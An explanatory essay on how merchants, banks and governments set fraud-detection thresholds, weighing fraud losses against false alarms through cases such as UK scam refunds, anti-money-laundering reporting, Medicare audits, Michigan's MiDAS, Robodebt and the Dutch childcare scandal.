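Fraudsters test a merchant's defences to see what gets through. Butler and colleagues expect fraudulent orders to gather just below any fixed cut-off, which makes the merchant's probabilities wrong near the cut-off, where they matter most. Suppose 100 orders of $500 each have a 12% chance of fraud, so 12 are fraudulent, and the merchant passes them all. If fraudsters learn to imitate these orders and add 30 more, 42 of the 130 are fraudulent. The true probability is now about 32%, far above the cut-off, but the detector still gives each order a score of 12%.

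Butler and colleagues combine the scores of several detectors and keep adjusting how much each one counts as they learn which orders were fraudulent. Orders close to the cut-off affect these adjustments most, so the system reacts fastest where fraudsters are likely to gather. Their chart shows lower fraud losses at Amazon after the system was introduced, but they don't report the amount saved. A merchant can also investigate a few randomly chosen orders below the cut-off, which reveals new kinds of fraud sooner and makes it harder for fraudsters to work out where the cut-off is.

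Fraudsters can also exploit cut-offs that depend on the order's value. In the earlier table, the merchant investigates a $500 order if the chance of fraud is above 14.4%, but a $50 order only if it is above 43%. A fraudster could therefore avoid investigation by splitting a $500 order into ten $50 orders, unless the merchant adds up recent orders from the same card, account or address.

Patient fraudsters can exploit a good record too. In *bust-out fraud*, they open a credit card account, make small purchases and may pay the bill a few times, then spend as much as they can and disappear. McKenzie warns that a hacked account with ten years of honest purchases is more dangerous than a new one, because the merchant has stopped checking it closely.

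Sharing information between banks helps only to a limited extent. In the data behind *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces*, sharing exact fingerprints of confirmed frauds one day after each transaction raised the detection rate for organised fraud by 6.7 percentage points. But 78% of the payments by fraud rings occurred before any bank had confirmed that the ring existed.

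## Who bears fraud losses and who sets the threshold

A merchant that compares its own fraud losses with its own lost sales will find its own best threshold. That threshold is also best for society only if the merchant bears the full cost of both errors. In practice, banks, merchants and customers share these costs, and whoever sets the threshold has little reason to count the others' share.

### A bank that bears a fifth of the losses

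Suppose a bank can check a $1,000 transfer by phoning the customer, which costs $10 and always reveals a fraud. Total cost is lowest when the bank checks transfers with more than a 1% chance of fraud, the same cut-off as for the €1,000 transfer in the previous section. But if the bank bears only 20% of fraud losses and its customers bear the rest, a missed fraud costs it $200, so it will check only transfers with more than a 5% chance of fraud (10 ÷ 200). A transfer with a 3% chance of fraud has an expected loss of $30. The bank bears only $6 of that, so it won't spend $10 to prevent it.

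The table shows the result for 10,000 such transfers, with the same mix of risks as the 10,000 orders in the previous section:

| | Cut-off of 1% | Cut-off of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers checked | 1,000 | 200 |
| Cost of checks | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Fraud losses | $9,000 | $25,000 |
| Total cost | $19,000 | $27,000 |
| Part of the total that the bank pays | $11,800 | $7,000 |

The bank saves $4,800 by using the higher cut-off, and its customers lose an extra $12,800.

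Making the bank pay for all fraud would solve the problem if checks did not inconvenience customers. If each call costs an honest customer $20 in time and delay, the best cut-off rises to 2.9%. A bank that pays for all the fraud but none of this customer cost will still use 1% and will phone too many people. In this example, it would choose the right cut-off if it bore about 34% of the fraud losses. Competition also helps, because a bank that annoys its customers too often will lose some of them.

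### The loss on a stolen credit card

When a thief uses a stolen credit card in the United States, the cardholder loses very little. Credit cards fall under the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z. The official text of the regulation, in the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, limits the cardholder's liability to $50 or the amount the thief obtained before the cardholder reported the loss, whichever is less. McKenzie attributes the $50 limit to Regulation E, but that regulation covers electronic transfers, such as debit card payments. If the thief orders online or by telephone using only the details on the card, the cardholder owes nothing. The bank that issued the card has to prove that the conditions for any liability have been met. Congress added the act's section on cardholder liability in 1970, according to the text on govinfo.

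McKenzie says that issuers almost always waive the $50. The issuer then recovers the money from the company that processed the payment, which recovers it from the merchant. Manne (2009), in *Allocating the Costs of Fraud*, describes a different outcome, in which the issuer guarantees the payment as long as the merchant followed the card network's authorisation rules. Both outcomes occur, with issuers generally bearing the loss when a merchant has properly checked a card in a shop, and online merchants usually bearing it themselves.

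This gives issuers a reason to be too strict in shops and too lenient online. If a merchant has a 10% margin on a $500 purchase, total cost is lowest when the issuer declines payments with more than a 10% chance of fraud. An issuer with a 1.75% fee, as in the Spanish bank study, earns $8.75 if the buyer is honest. If it is liable for fraud, it loses about $491 when the buyer is a thief, so its own best cut-off is a 1.75% chance of fraud. If it can recover the loss from the merchant, it has little reason to decline any payment.

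Manne argues that the fee lets card networks move fraud costs to whoever can best bear them. The fee encourages issuers to be lenient, because they earn nothing on a declined payment, but in this example it would have to be 10% to raise a liable issuer's cut-off to the best level. Fear of losing customers to another card probably encourages leniency more than the fee does.

An online merchant's incentives are better, because it bears most of the cost of both accepting fraudulent orders and rejecting legitimate ones. Identity theft is harder to handle because a lender can gain customers by barely checking who is applying, while the victim has to spend months clearing their name. McKenzie sees room for regulation where firms can "spend other people's risk budgets" in this way.

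### Refunds for British scam victims

Fraudsters also trick people into sending money themselves, for example by posing as their bank. In Britain, this is called an *authorised push payment (APP) scam*. Since October 2024, the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required payment firms to refund most people who lose money this way over Faster Payments, the country's instant transfer system. In 2023, under an earlier voluntary code, member firms refunded 68% of their customers' losses, while firms outside the code, excluding one bank with its own refund guarantee, refunded 17%.

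The victim's firm must normally reimburse the victim within five business days, and the firm that received the money covers half. Firms may deduct up to £100, need not refund more than £85,000 per claim, and can refuse customers who were not careful enough. The deduction and the carelessness exception don't apply to people whose vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves. The rule excludes payments abroad, payments to crypto exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts.

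Making receiving firms pay a share was the larger change, because few had paid anything before. These firms are often the only ones who can see that criminals are using an account to collect stolen money. But splitting the loss gives each firm only half the incentive to prevent fraud. In the earlier example, each would check only transfers with more than a 2% chance of fraud, instead of 1%.

In July 2026, the PSR reported that firms had refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, in the 18 months to March 2026. Customers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 were eligible, and firms closed 82% within five business days. The 88% excludes losses the rule does not cover. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, includes most of these losses and finds that refunds rose from 54% to 65% of losses.

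Frontier Economics also estimates that losses to these scams were 21% lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported more claims in 2025, but it counts scams when firms close the claim, and victims of investment scams can take more than a year to notice. The evaluation compares the costs and benefits as follows:

| | £ million per year |
|---|---|
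| Fall in scam losses | +73 |
| Firms' extra spending on prevention, claims and compliance | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **+17 to +29** |
| Likely fall in scams that victims had not yet reported | +18 |
| Rise in scams involving payments abroad, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit including these** | **−4 to +8** |

Refunds don't appear in the table because they only move money from firms to customers. Frontier Economics thinks the true benefit is higher, since fraud would probably have grown without the rule. But the rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Frontier's best evidence that the rule worked is that the firms with the highest fraud rates improved the most. The five firms receiving the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five receiving the least cut it by 23% at most. Some of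 this difference would have appeared anyway, because firms with an unusually bad year tend to move back towards the average.

The table also leaves out the cost of false alarms. Firms now question or hold more payments, mainly risky ones, but total use of Faster Payments has kept growing. Nobody has measured how many honest payments firms delay. If each delay costs a customer the equivalent of £5, between 3.4 and 5.8 million delays a year would cancel out the first net benefit in the table.

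Critics of such refunds worry that customers will become careless. The PSR sees no sign of this, because firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care and the share has recently fallen. That is weak evidence, since firms told Frontier Economics that it is hard to reject claims on this ground even when they think a customer was careless. One firm did so in more than a quarter of cases and others never did. Low awareness is a better reason to doubt that carelessness has increased, since only 24% of consumers knew about the policy in January 2025. If more people learn about it, they may take less care. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value because the customer had invented the scam, though a few firms suspect that such claims are becoming more common.

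The rule gives social media and telephone companies no incentive to stop the many scams that begin on their services, because they pay none of the refunds. They may be able to stop some of these scams more cheaply than a bank can.

### Money laundering and the "crying wolf" model

Banks have the opposite incentive when they look for money laundering. US banks must send a *suspicious activity report* to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, when they suspect that a customer is moving criminal money. The authorities can fine a bank heavily for failing to report but rarely penalise a needless report. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in the 2025 fiscal year.

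Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf*, shows how such fines can make reports less useful. In his model, a bank monitors a transaction and sees either a suspicious or a reassuring signal. The authorities see only whether the bank filed a report, and use this to decide how hard to investigate. They fine the bank if they uncover laundering that it did not report. Once the bank has seen the signal, it should file a report if

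chance of laundering × chance of discovery × fine > cost of filing

Suppose that 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. About 11% of transactions then look suspicious, and 8.3% of those are laundering, compared with 0.11% of the rest. If monitoring costs $5 per transaction, filing costs $100 and the authorities discover 5% of unreported laundering, the bank's best policy depends on the fine:

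| Fine | What the bank does | Share of reports that concern laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Below $35,000 | Doesn't monitor or report | No reports |
| $35,000 to $1.8 million | Reports suspicious transactions | 8.3% |
| Above $1.8 million | Reports everything | 1% |

With the highest fines, every transaction is reported, so the authorities learn nothing from a report. They prosecute no more launderers than they would without any reports, and the monitoring and paperwork are wasted.

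Takáts recommends lower fines, and possibly a fee for each report. In this example, with a $400 fee, the bank would report everything only if the fine exceeded $8.9 million. The fee would also raise the fine needed to make the bank monitor at all, to about $131,000. He also argues that fines should be lower for more harmful kinds of laundering, because the authorities investigate these more thoroughly. A bank that fails to report them is more likely to be caught, so a smaller fine has the same effect.

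The evidence for the model is mixed. Takáts points out that American fines and reports had both increased while prosecutions for money laundering had fallen, but prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Moderate pressure may therefore improve reporting even if extreme pressure ruins it. Real reports also contain details that the authorities can search, whereas a report in the model conveys only that the bank filed it, so additional reports probably dilute the information less than the model predicts.

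### How much the reports are used

US financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000, which are required even when nothing seems suspicious. Ten institutions filed about 45% of the suspicious activity reports in 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*, so the policies of a few large banks strongly affect the total.

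The best evidence that investigators use the reports comes from criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service. Of the investigations they opened in 2025, 11.7% began with a report from a financial institution, usually a suspicious activity report. FinCEN also says that in 88.6% of the cases these investigators opened, a main subject appeared in at least one report. That figure is weaker evidence, because anyone who handles a lot of cash is likely to appear in a cash report.

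At the FBI, 38.8% of active investigations into complex financial crime were linked to a suspicious activity report, compared with 15.1% of those into international terrorism. In the five FBI programmes that FinCEN lists, about 20,000 of the year's reports, or roughly 0.4% of the total, named someone under investigation. The other 99.6% aren't necessarily useless, because hundreds of other agencies also use the reports and an old report can become useful years later.

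In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 users, 91% said the data were valuable for detecting and deterring crime. FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness, and people who find the data useful were probably more likely to answer. Nobody has published how many more crimes the authorities solve because of an additional 100,000 reports, which is the figure that would matter most for setting a threshold.

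### Closed accounts and the changes of 2025 and 2026

A bank can also protect itself by closing an account. If an account earns $200 a year but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a $5 million penalty, the expected penalty is $500 and the bank should close it. The customer is almost certainly honest and may struggle to find another bank, but the bank does not count that harm when it decides.

American authorities have begun to reduce the pressure on banks. In October 2025, FinCEN and the bank regulators issued joint guidance meant to cut unnecessary filings, as JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* explains. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a broader reform under which a bank with a properly designed programme would generally face enforcement only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus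 on Results Not Paper* (2026) reports that FinCEN accepted that banks can't detect every illicit transaction, so it has in effect rejected zero tolerance for missed reports.

The practical effect may be modest. Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026) notes that FinCEN's director described a similar enforcement policy in 2014, yet banks still filed millions of reports. The Federal Reserve made a matching proposal in July, according to *Fed proposal calls for higher threshold for BSA/AML citation* (Campbell, 2026). In late October, FinCEN's reform was still only a proposal, and *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) describes a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or just weaker. Either result is possible in Takáts's model, because banks stop monitoring if the fine is too low. Takáts also suggested charging banks for needless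 reports, which the reform would not do. In November, FinCEN proposed more flexible rules for checking customers, which the chairman of the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, welcomed.

The government's campaign against account closures has focused on banks' policies about their reputations, not on suspicious activity reports. In October 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, found that the nine largest had policies that may have denied people services because of their beliefs or lawful businesses (*OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies*, 2026). Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) quotes experts who saw political motives behind the findings. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also promised action against discriminatory closures, though Law360's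 *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* questions whether the bureau has the authority.

Neither effort would do much to help an honest customer whose transfers looked odd. Regulators have said that banks may explain why they closed an account, as long as they do not reveal that they filed a suspicious activity report. Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, argues that explanations should be compulsory. Explanations could help some launderers learn what to avoid, but they would also let honest customers correct mistakes. Without them, a bank that closes an account or a merchant who refuses an order seldom learns whether the customer was honest.

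## How much to spend on catching fraud in public programmes

A bank can leave its customers to bear part of its fraud losses, but a government pays for both the fraud in its own programmes and the investigators. It therefore has to choose an enforcement budget as well as a threshold for acting. The standard analysis comes from the economist Gary Becker, who asked in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) "how many offenses should be permitted".

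### Where the next dollar stops paying

Becker looked for the policy that minimises the total loss from crime, *L*:

*L* = *D*(*O*) + *C*(*p*, *O*) + *b* × *p* × *f* × *O*

The first term is the net harm from *O* offences. The second is spending on police, investigators and courts, where *p* is now the probability that an offence leads to a conviction. The third is the social loss from punishment. Each convicted offender loses *f*, and *b* converts that into a loss to society as a whole. For a fine, *b* is about zero, because someone else receives the money. For prison, it is above 1, because taxpayers pay for guards and buildings on top of what the prisoner loses.

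Raising *p* costs money but deters some offences. If the punishment is a fine, the loss is lowest where

*C*ₚ + *C*ₒ × *O*ₚ = −*D*′ × *O*ₚ

Here *O*ₚ, which is negative, is the change in the number of offences when *p* rises slightly. *C*ₚ is the direct cost of raising *p*, *C*ₒ is the cost of dealing with one more offence, and *D*′ is the harm one more offence does. The left side is the extra spending, minus what the government saves from having fewer offences to deal with. The right side is the harm this spending prevents. The government should therefore keep spending until the next dollar prevents only a dollar of harm. If it uses prison, it must also count any change in the cost of punishment.

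Suppose that a benefit programme would lose $100 million a year to fraud if nobody looked for it, and that each extra $10 million of enforcement prevents less than the last:

| Spending on enforcement | Fraud prevented by the last $10 million | Fraud that remains | Spending plus fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | – | $100 million | $100 million |
| $10 million | $40 million | $60 million | $70 million |
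| $20 million | $20 million | $40 million | $60 million |
| $30 million | $10 million | $30 million | $60 million |
| $40 million | $5 million | $25 million | $65 million |
| $50 million | $2.5 million | $22.5 million | $72.5 million |

The government should spend between $20 million and $30 million and accept at least $30 million of fraud. Spending $50 million would reduce fraud further but leave taxpayers worse off.

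The table counts a dollar of fraud as a dollar of harm to society, even though the cheat gains what taxpayers lose. Becker argued that fraudsters also use up time and equipment and risk prison. If they compete with one another, these costs will come close to the amount they steal, so that amount roughly measures the real harm. This argument applies better to organised fraud than to a single lie on a form, which takes almost no effort.

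In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970), George Stigler doubted that society puts any value on an offender's gains. He agreed with Becker that complete enforcement is too expensive. He wrote that a government with enough police could identify almost every speeding driver, but that such spending makes sense only for crimes of enormous importance.

If offenders care only about the average punishment, *p* × *f*, a government can spend less on investigators and deter just as much crime by doubling the fine when the chance of conviction halves. Stigler objected that punishments also have to discourage people from committing larger offences instead of smaller ones. If a thief would already lose a hand for taking $5, the threat of punishment gives him no reason to take $5 rather than $5,000.

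### The cost of punishing innocent people

Stigler also pointed out that an agency could easily catch most guilty people if nobody minded how many innocent ones it convicted. Such convictions harm the innocent and weaken deterrence, because people gain less by obeying the law if they may be punished anyway. In his example, a one in ten chance of a $1,000 fine gives an average punishment of $100. If the authorities also fined 4% of law-abiding people, obeying the law would save a person only $60.

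The budget calculation should include the harm to innocent people. If each $10 million of enforcement in the table also led to 1,000 false accusations, and each accusation did $5,000 of harm, every step would cost $15 million. The second step, which prevents $20 million of fraud, would still be worthwhile, but the third would not.

An enforcement agency has little reason to make this calculation, because other people bear the harm. Stigler proposed that the state should reimburse the defence costs of people it charged and failed to convict. He also complained that nobody could tell from agencies' annual reports whether their budgets were too large or too small. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, reported inspecting 12,625 plants in 1966 to check fur and textile labels and settling 213 cases, but neither number measures how much mislabelling the inspections prevented.

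### The return on Medicare audits

Maggie Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, measured the deterrent effect of audits in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for elderly and disabled people. Medicare hired private firms to find unnecessary hospital stays and reclaim the payments. These audits covered honest misjudgements as well as fraud. Hospitals can't always tell which patients need a bed, and they had little reason to get better at judging this while Medicare paid for every stay.

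An auditing firm's software flagged suspicious claims, and a nurse or medical billing specialist then read the patient's records. In 2011, 57% of these reviews found nothing wrong, 37% found that Medicare had paid too much, and 6% that it had paid too little. The firms kept 9% to 12.5% of the payments they corrected.

Because the firms chose which claims to audit, heavily audited hospitals may already have differed from others. Shi therefore compared hospitals within 100 miles of a border between two firms' territories with their neighbours on the other side, before and after 2011, when Medicare first let the firms challenge whether a stay was necessary. Four firms each covered a group of states, and some audited much more than others. One hospital in Oklahoma had 1.44% of its admissions audited, while the average for its neighbours in Kansas was 5.42%. To exclude the effect of a hospital's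 own conduct, Shi predicted its audit rate from the rates at other hospitals in the same state.

Hospitals were admitting about 2% fewer Medicare patients by 2012 where the share of admissions audited in 2011 was one percentage point higher. Most of the reduction was in stays of two days or less. By 2015, the extra auditing had cost Medicare about $88,000 per hospital and saved it between $2.08 million and $2.57 million, or $24 to $29 for every dollar spent. The range depends on how much of the reclaimed money Medicare later returned to hospitals in a settlement. Admissions that hospitals no longer made accounted for 89% of the savings on Shi's main assumption about that amount, and 72% on the alternative. An agency that counted only the money its auditors recovered would miss most of the savings.

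Hospitals also spent $178 to $218 for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Most of this spending came in 2011, and some of it probably went on software that checks whether a patient needs to be admitted. Adding it to Medicare's own spending lowers the return to between $3.80 and $4.70 per dollar. Even that may overstate the benefit to society. Short stays were especially profitable for hospitals, so part of Medicare's saving was profit that hospitals lost.

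The savings would be worth much less if hospitals had turned away people who needed care. Shi tested this using a 2013 rule that stopped the firms from questioning the need for any stay that lasted past two midnights, counting from the patient's arrival. Patients who arrived just after midnight were less likely to stay past a second midnight than those who arrived just before, so they were more likely to face an audit. Florida hospitals became less likely to admit emergency patients who arrived after midnight, by up to 25% for those of moderate severity. They mostly kept these patients under observation instead of sending them home.

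The patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. The Florida data did not record deaths, but a less reliable check using national Medicare records found no increase in deaths either. The evidence is reassuring about emergency patients, though it can't rule out harms that neither measure would detect.

A return of $24 per dollar suggests that Medicare audited too little in 2011, but it does not give the return on the next dollar. Shi's figure is an average over a one-percentage-point increase in the audit rate, which meant 46% more auditing. The firms worked on commission and presumably chose the most doubtful claims first, so further audits would have found less. In the earlier table, a government that spends $40 million prevents an average of $1.88 of fraud per dollar, but only 50 cents per dollar with the last $10 million. If hospitals' costs stayed at about 22 cents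 per dollar saved, Medicare should expand its audits until the next dollar saves only about $1.28, though nobody knows what audit rate that would be.

Medicare instead cut the audits back sharply by 2015, after hospitals complained, but admissions did not rebound. Hospitals still had their new software and could not be sure that the audits would stay limited. Shi suggests that a short period of intensive auditing might therefore achieve much of what permanent auditing would.

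### Social Security's three-day hold

A much less successful check began on 14 April 2025, when the US Social Security Administration started holding telephone benefit claims for up to three business days while software checked them for signs of fraud. In an internal memo of 9 May (Social Security Administration, 2025), the head of operations told the commissioner that the hold had cut field offices' ability to process telephone retirement claims on time by 25%, and that none of the flagged cases had so far shown a high probability of fraud.

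Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* gives a slightly different but also tiny count of two claims with a high probability of fraud out of more than 110,000. If every claim was held for three days, claimants waited about 330,000 days in total. If stopping the two suspicious claims saved the agency $25,000 each, the hold was worthwhile only if each day of delay did less than about 15 cents of harm. The agency dropped the hold in mid-May and said it would refine the software to flag only the most suspicious claims.

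A one-month test can't show how many fraudsters the hold deterred. The agency had announced the policy in advance, so some may have stayed away or switched to another method, and the test would not have counted them. The software may also have missed frauds that would come to light only when the real owner of a stolen identity applied for benefits. To measure deterrence, the agency would have needed to compare telephone claims before and after the announcement and follow them for longer. Even so, the case for the hold was weak because there was little fraud to deter. Nextgov/FCW reports that improper payments of every kind, including the agency's own mistakes, make up only 0.3% of what these programmes pay out.

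The agency's checks on telephone requests to change a bank account are harder to judge. Between 29 March and 26 April, they flagged more than 20,000 Social Security numbers, and up to 72% of the people flagged did not try again. A spokesperson called this "a strong indicator that many attempts may not have been legitimate" and estimated that the checks had saved $19.9 million. But an elderly person who failed the check and could not travel to an office might also have given up. The agency could estimate how many of the people who gave up were legitimate by contacting a random sample of them at the addresses it already had.

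### False accusations in Michigan

A false alarm at Social Security usually meant a delay or a trip to an office, whereas in Michigan it meant a penalty for fraud. From 2013, the state's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to look for fraudulent claims, and in many cases the system made the finding of fraud automatically.

The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. According to the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), it reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had passed to an investigator. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024) gives the more commonly quoted error rate of 93%, but the Associated Press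 (2017) attributes that figure to an earlier review of just over 20,000 computer-only cases.

Most of the people the state cleared had received too much money but had not intended to defraud anyone. A computer can find an overpayment by comparing records, but those records seldom show whether the claimant lied or misunderstood a form. Human investigators reduced the errors but did not come close to eliminating them.

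At an error rate of 85%, Michigan's computer wrongly flagged between five and six people for fraud for every correct finding. Some payment-fraud detectors are wrong even more often and still do more good than harm, because a shop can resolve a false alarm by texting the customer a code. Michigan's mistake was to treat a flag as proof of fraud. The state seized wages and tax refunds, and Carr reports that some people lost their homes or went bankrupt.

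By 2019, Michigan had refunded $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, or about $520 each (State of Michigan, *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019). In January 2024, a court approved a further settlement of $20 million for about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. Most of the people Michigan wrongly accused received no share of this settlement because the state's Supreme Court had limited the group to those who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015 (Michigan Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*, 2022).

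### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, calculated welfare debts by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they had correctly claimed benefits. The government then demanded the money back, and claimants often had to disprove the debt with old payslips.

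More than 500,000 people were victims of Australia's Robodebt scheme, according to the Prime Minister's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", according to another Australian Government statement with the same title. In 2020, the government agreed to repay A$751 million it had collected unlawfully, plus A$112 million in interest, The Conversation reports.

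In June 2026, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists a further A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the settlement. Including earlier compensation, the scheme's mistakes will have cost the government up to A$660 million, not counting refunds or the cost of collecting the debts. The scheme was meant to save money, and this total also leaves out the distress of the people it pursued.

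In the Netherlands, the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2004 and 2019. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that parents had to repay all the benefit they had ever received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes. Stigler's objection to severe punishment applies here, since a parent who forgot a document could lose as much as one who claimed for a child who didn't exist. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, though the benefit debts may not have caused every removal.

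A Dutch parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authorities had breached basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned over the findings, according to the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service*.

The Dutch government told parliament that officials had assessed more than 69,000 applications for compensation by the end of 2025. Each parent recognised as a victim received at least €30,000, and €40,400 on average. The government told the Dutch senate that these payments totalled more than €1.7 billion (Eerste Kamer, 2026), which implies about 42,000 recognised parents. Many are still waiting for compensation for further losses.

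The compensation scheme then ran into the opposite problem. In June 2026, the newspaper NRC claimed that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to. Officials had accepted parents' word that they never received a letter asking for information, because they believed the government's records of these letters were incomplete. NL Times' *20000 parents wrongly compensated victims benefits scandal sources say* (2026) reports that the ministry did not explicitly deny the findings at first. But in July, the responsible minister at the Dutch Ministry of Finance (2026) called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. She argued that the records show only that the tax office sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent replied.

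If NRC is right, the mistaken payments come to at least €600 million. The minister has refused to reassess the parents, because doing so would delay the scheme and frighten people the state had already harmed. That may be the right choice even if many of the payments were mistakes. Checking each parent's losses in detail is slow, and the ministry estimated that one committee would have needed another ten to twenty years to clear its queue.

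### Pandemic aid

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States deliberately accepted more fraud to pay people quickly. Congress created a new unemployment benefit for self-employed people and others the ordinary system did not cover, and at first applicants only had to declare that they were eligible. The government also made few checks before lending money to businesses.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated in 2023 that fraudsters took $100 billion to $135 billion in unemployment benefits, or 11% to 15% of the total. The Small Business Administration's inspector general put potentially fraudulent business loans and grants at more than $200 billion, at least 17% of the money paid out. The agency itself put the likely figure at $36 billion. The two estimates for loans and grants differ so much partly because the inspector general counted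 payments with warning signs, which don't prove fraud.

Paying quickly may still have been the right choice despite these losses. If fraudsters took 11% to 15% of unemployment benefits, honest claimants received the other 85% to 89%. Suppose that full checks would have stopped all the fraud but delayed every honest payment by a month. Paying immediately was better if the delay would have cost honest claimants more than 12 to 18 cents for each dollar they were owed. A month's delay could easily have cost more than that for someone with rent to pay and no wages.

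But some of the missing checks would hardly have delayed anyone. The Labor Department's inspector general identified $45.6 billion in unemployment benefits that states may have paid to people who used the Social Security numbers of dead people or federal prisoners, claimed in several states, or used suspicious email addresses. A computer can compare such records quickly and refer only the matches to a person. The need for speed justified accepting claims that nobody could verify in time, but not skipping these quick checks.

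### McKenzie's case for stricter checks

McKenzie, who argued that merchants should accept some fraud, thinks many American public programmes accept far too much. In *Fraud Investigation is Believing Your Lying Eyes* (2026), he says officials have ignored obvious warning signs for years.

His main example is Minnesota. A 2019 report by the state's legislative auditor recorded that some of the state's investigators believed more than half of its payments to childcare centres were fraudulent. They had filmed centres with no children on days when they billed for children. The centres' evidence of attendance was often a handwritten sign-in sheet, which one teenager might have filled in for dozens of parents. To disprove it, investigators spent weeks watching the doors and counting children.

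Another Minnesota organisation, Feeding Our Future, claimed public money for meals that it mostly did not serve. The case has led to more than 70 indictments and 50 guilty pleas. McKenzie calculates that the organisation grew by 578% a year for two years, while Uber grew by 369% in its best year. He argues that an agency could find such frauds cheaply by looking at its fastest-growing recipients, or at what the people behind earlier frauds are doing now.

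McKenzie also wants agencies to check more claims before they pay. He cites research on Medicare's payments for ambulance rides to kidney dialysis, which found that criminal prosecutions reduced fraud by about 20% and requiring approval in advance reduced it by 68%. Approval in advance also affects every honest patient, so it makes most sense where fraud is common. The hold at Social Security was also a check before payment, and it found almost nothing. McKenzie would agree that it was the wrong target, since he criticises the federal government for concentrating on large programmes that are relatively resistant to fraud. He suggests focusing on newer or fast-growing ones instead, such as pandemic aid, genetic testing and medical transport.

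Minnesota officials have disputed the scale of childcare fraud. When the auditor's staff asked for an estimate, some officials would count only cases that had ended in a conviction. That standard is far too strict for measuring fraud, because most frauds never reach a court. But the investigators' figure of more than half of payments was an opinion, and the auditor did not confirm it. The auditor also could not substantiate a separate allegation that fraud cost the programme $100 million a year. Prosecutors had proved about $5 million to $6 million by then. The true amount was probably well above that, but nobody has established that it was half of all payments.

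The argument resumed after an independent journalist filmed apparently empty childcare centres in the state. Officials said in January 2026 that they had checked nine of the centres and found them "operating as expected", although four were still under investigation. McKenzie considers the journalist's standards of evidence poor. He argues that if half of all centres were fraudulent, anyone who picked nine would find some frauds, so the important question is how common fraud is. Unannounced visits to a random sample of centres would measure this better than either the video or the official checks.

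A more general objection is that stricter enforcement could repeat the mistakes of Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands. This applies less to McKenzie's proposals because he is mainly concerned with organisations that bill the government for many people. Those three governments pursued individuals, many of whom had little money and no lawyer. A fraudulent childcare centre can also steal far more than a parent who misreports a few hours of work, so investigating the centre is more likely to repay the cost.

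The objection has more force against McKenzie's suggestion that governments should act on weaker evidence, as card companies do. A business that loses its account with one card processor can usually apply to another, but a childcare centre that depends on state payments may have to close, and its families would lose their childcare. Another of his proposals avoids most of this harm. He once suggested that fraud analysts ask a business for a phone video of its workplace, which an honest owner can make in a few minutes. If a centre could not produce one, the state would have a good reason to send an inspector before paying the next bill.

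## When zero tolerance is the right policy

Arguments against accepting any errors sometimes justify a limit of zero, but more often they justify only a stricter threshold. People who make these arguments say that certain errors spread or can't be undone, that officials can't be trusted to weigh them, or that nobody may trade one person's injury for another's benefit.

### What "optimal" fraud means

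Part of the disagreement is about words. Neither side denies that a world without fraud would be better. McKenzie is arguing about the best policy when some people will cheat if they can. An easy checkout brings in money, but fraudsters use it too. He invites misunderstanding by writing that a business should "welcome greater than zero fraud", which suggests that the fraud itself is profitable. A merchant who found a free and painless way to stop the remaining fraud should adopt it.

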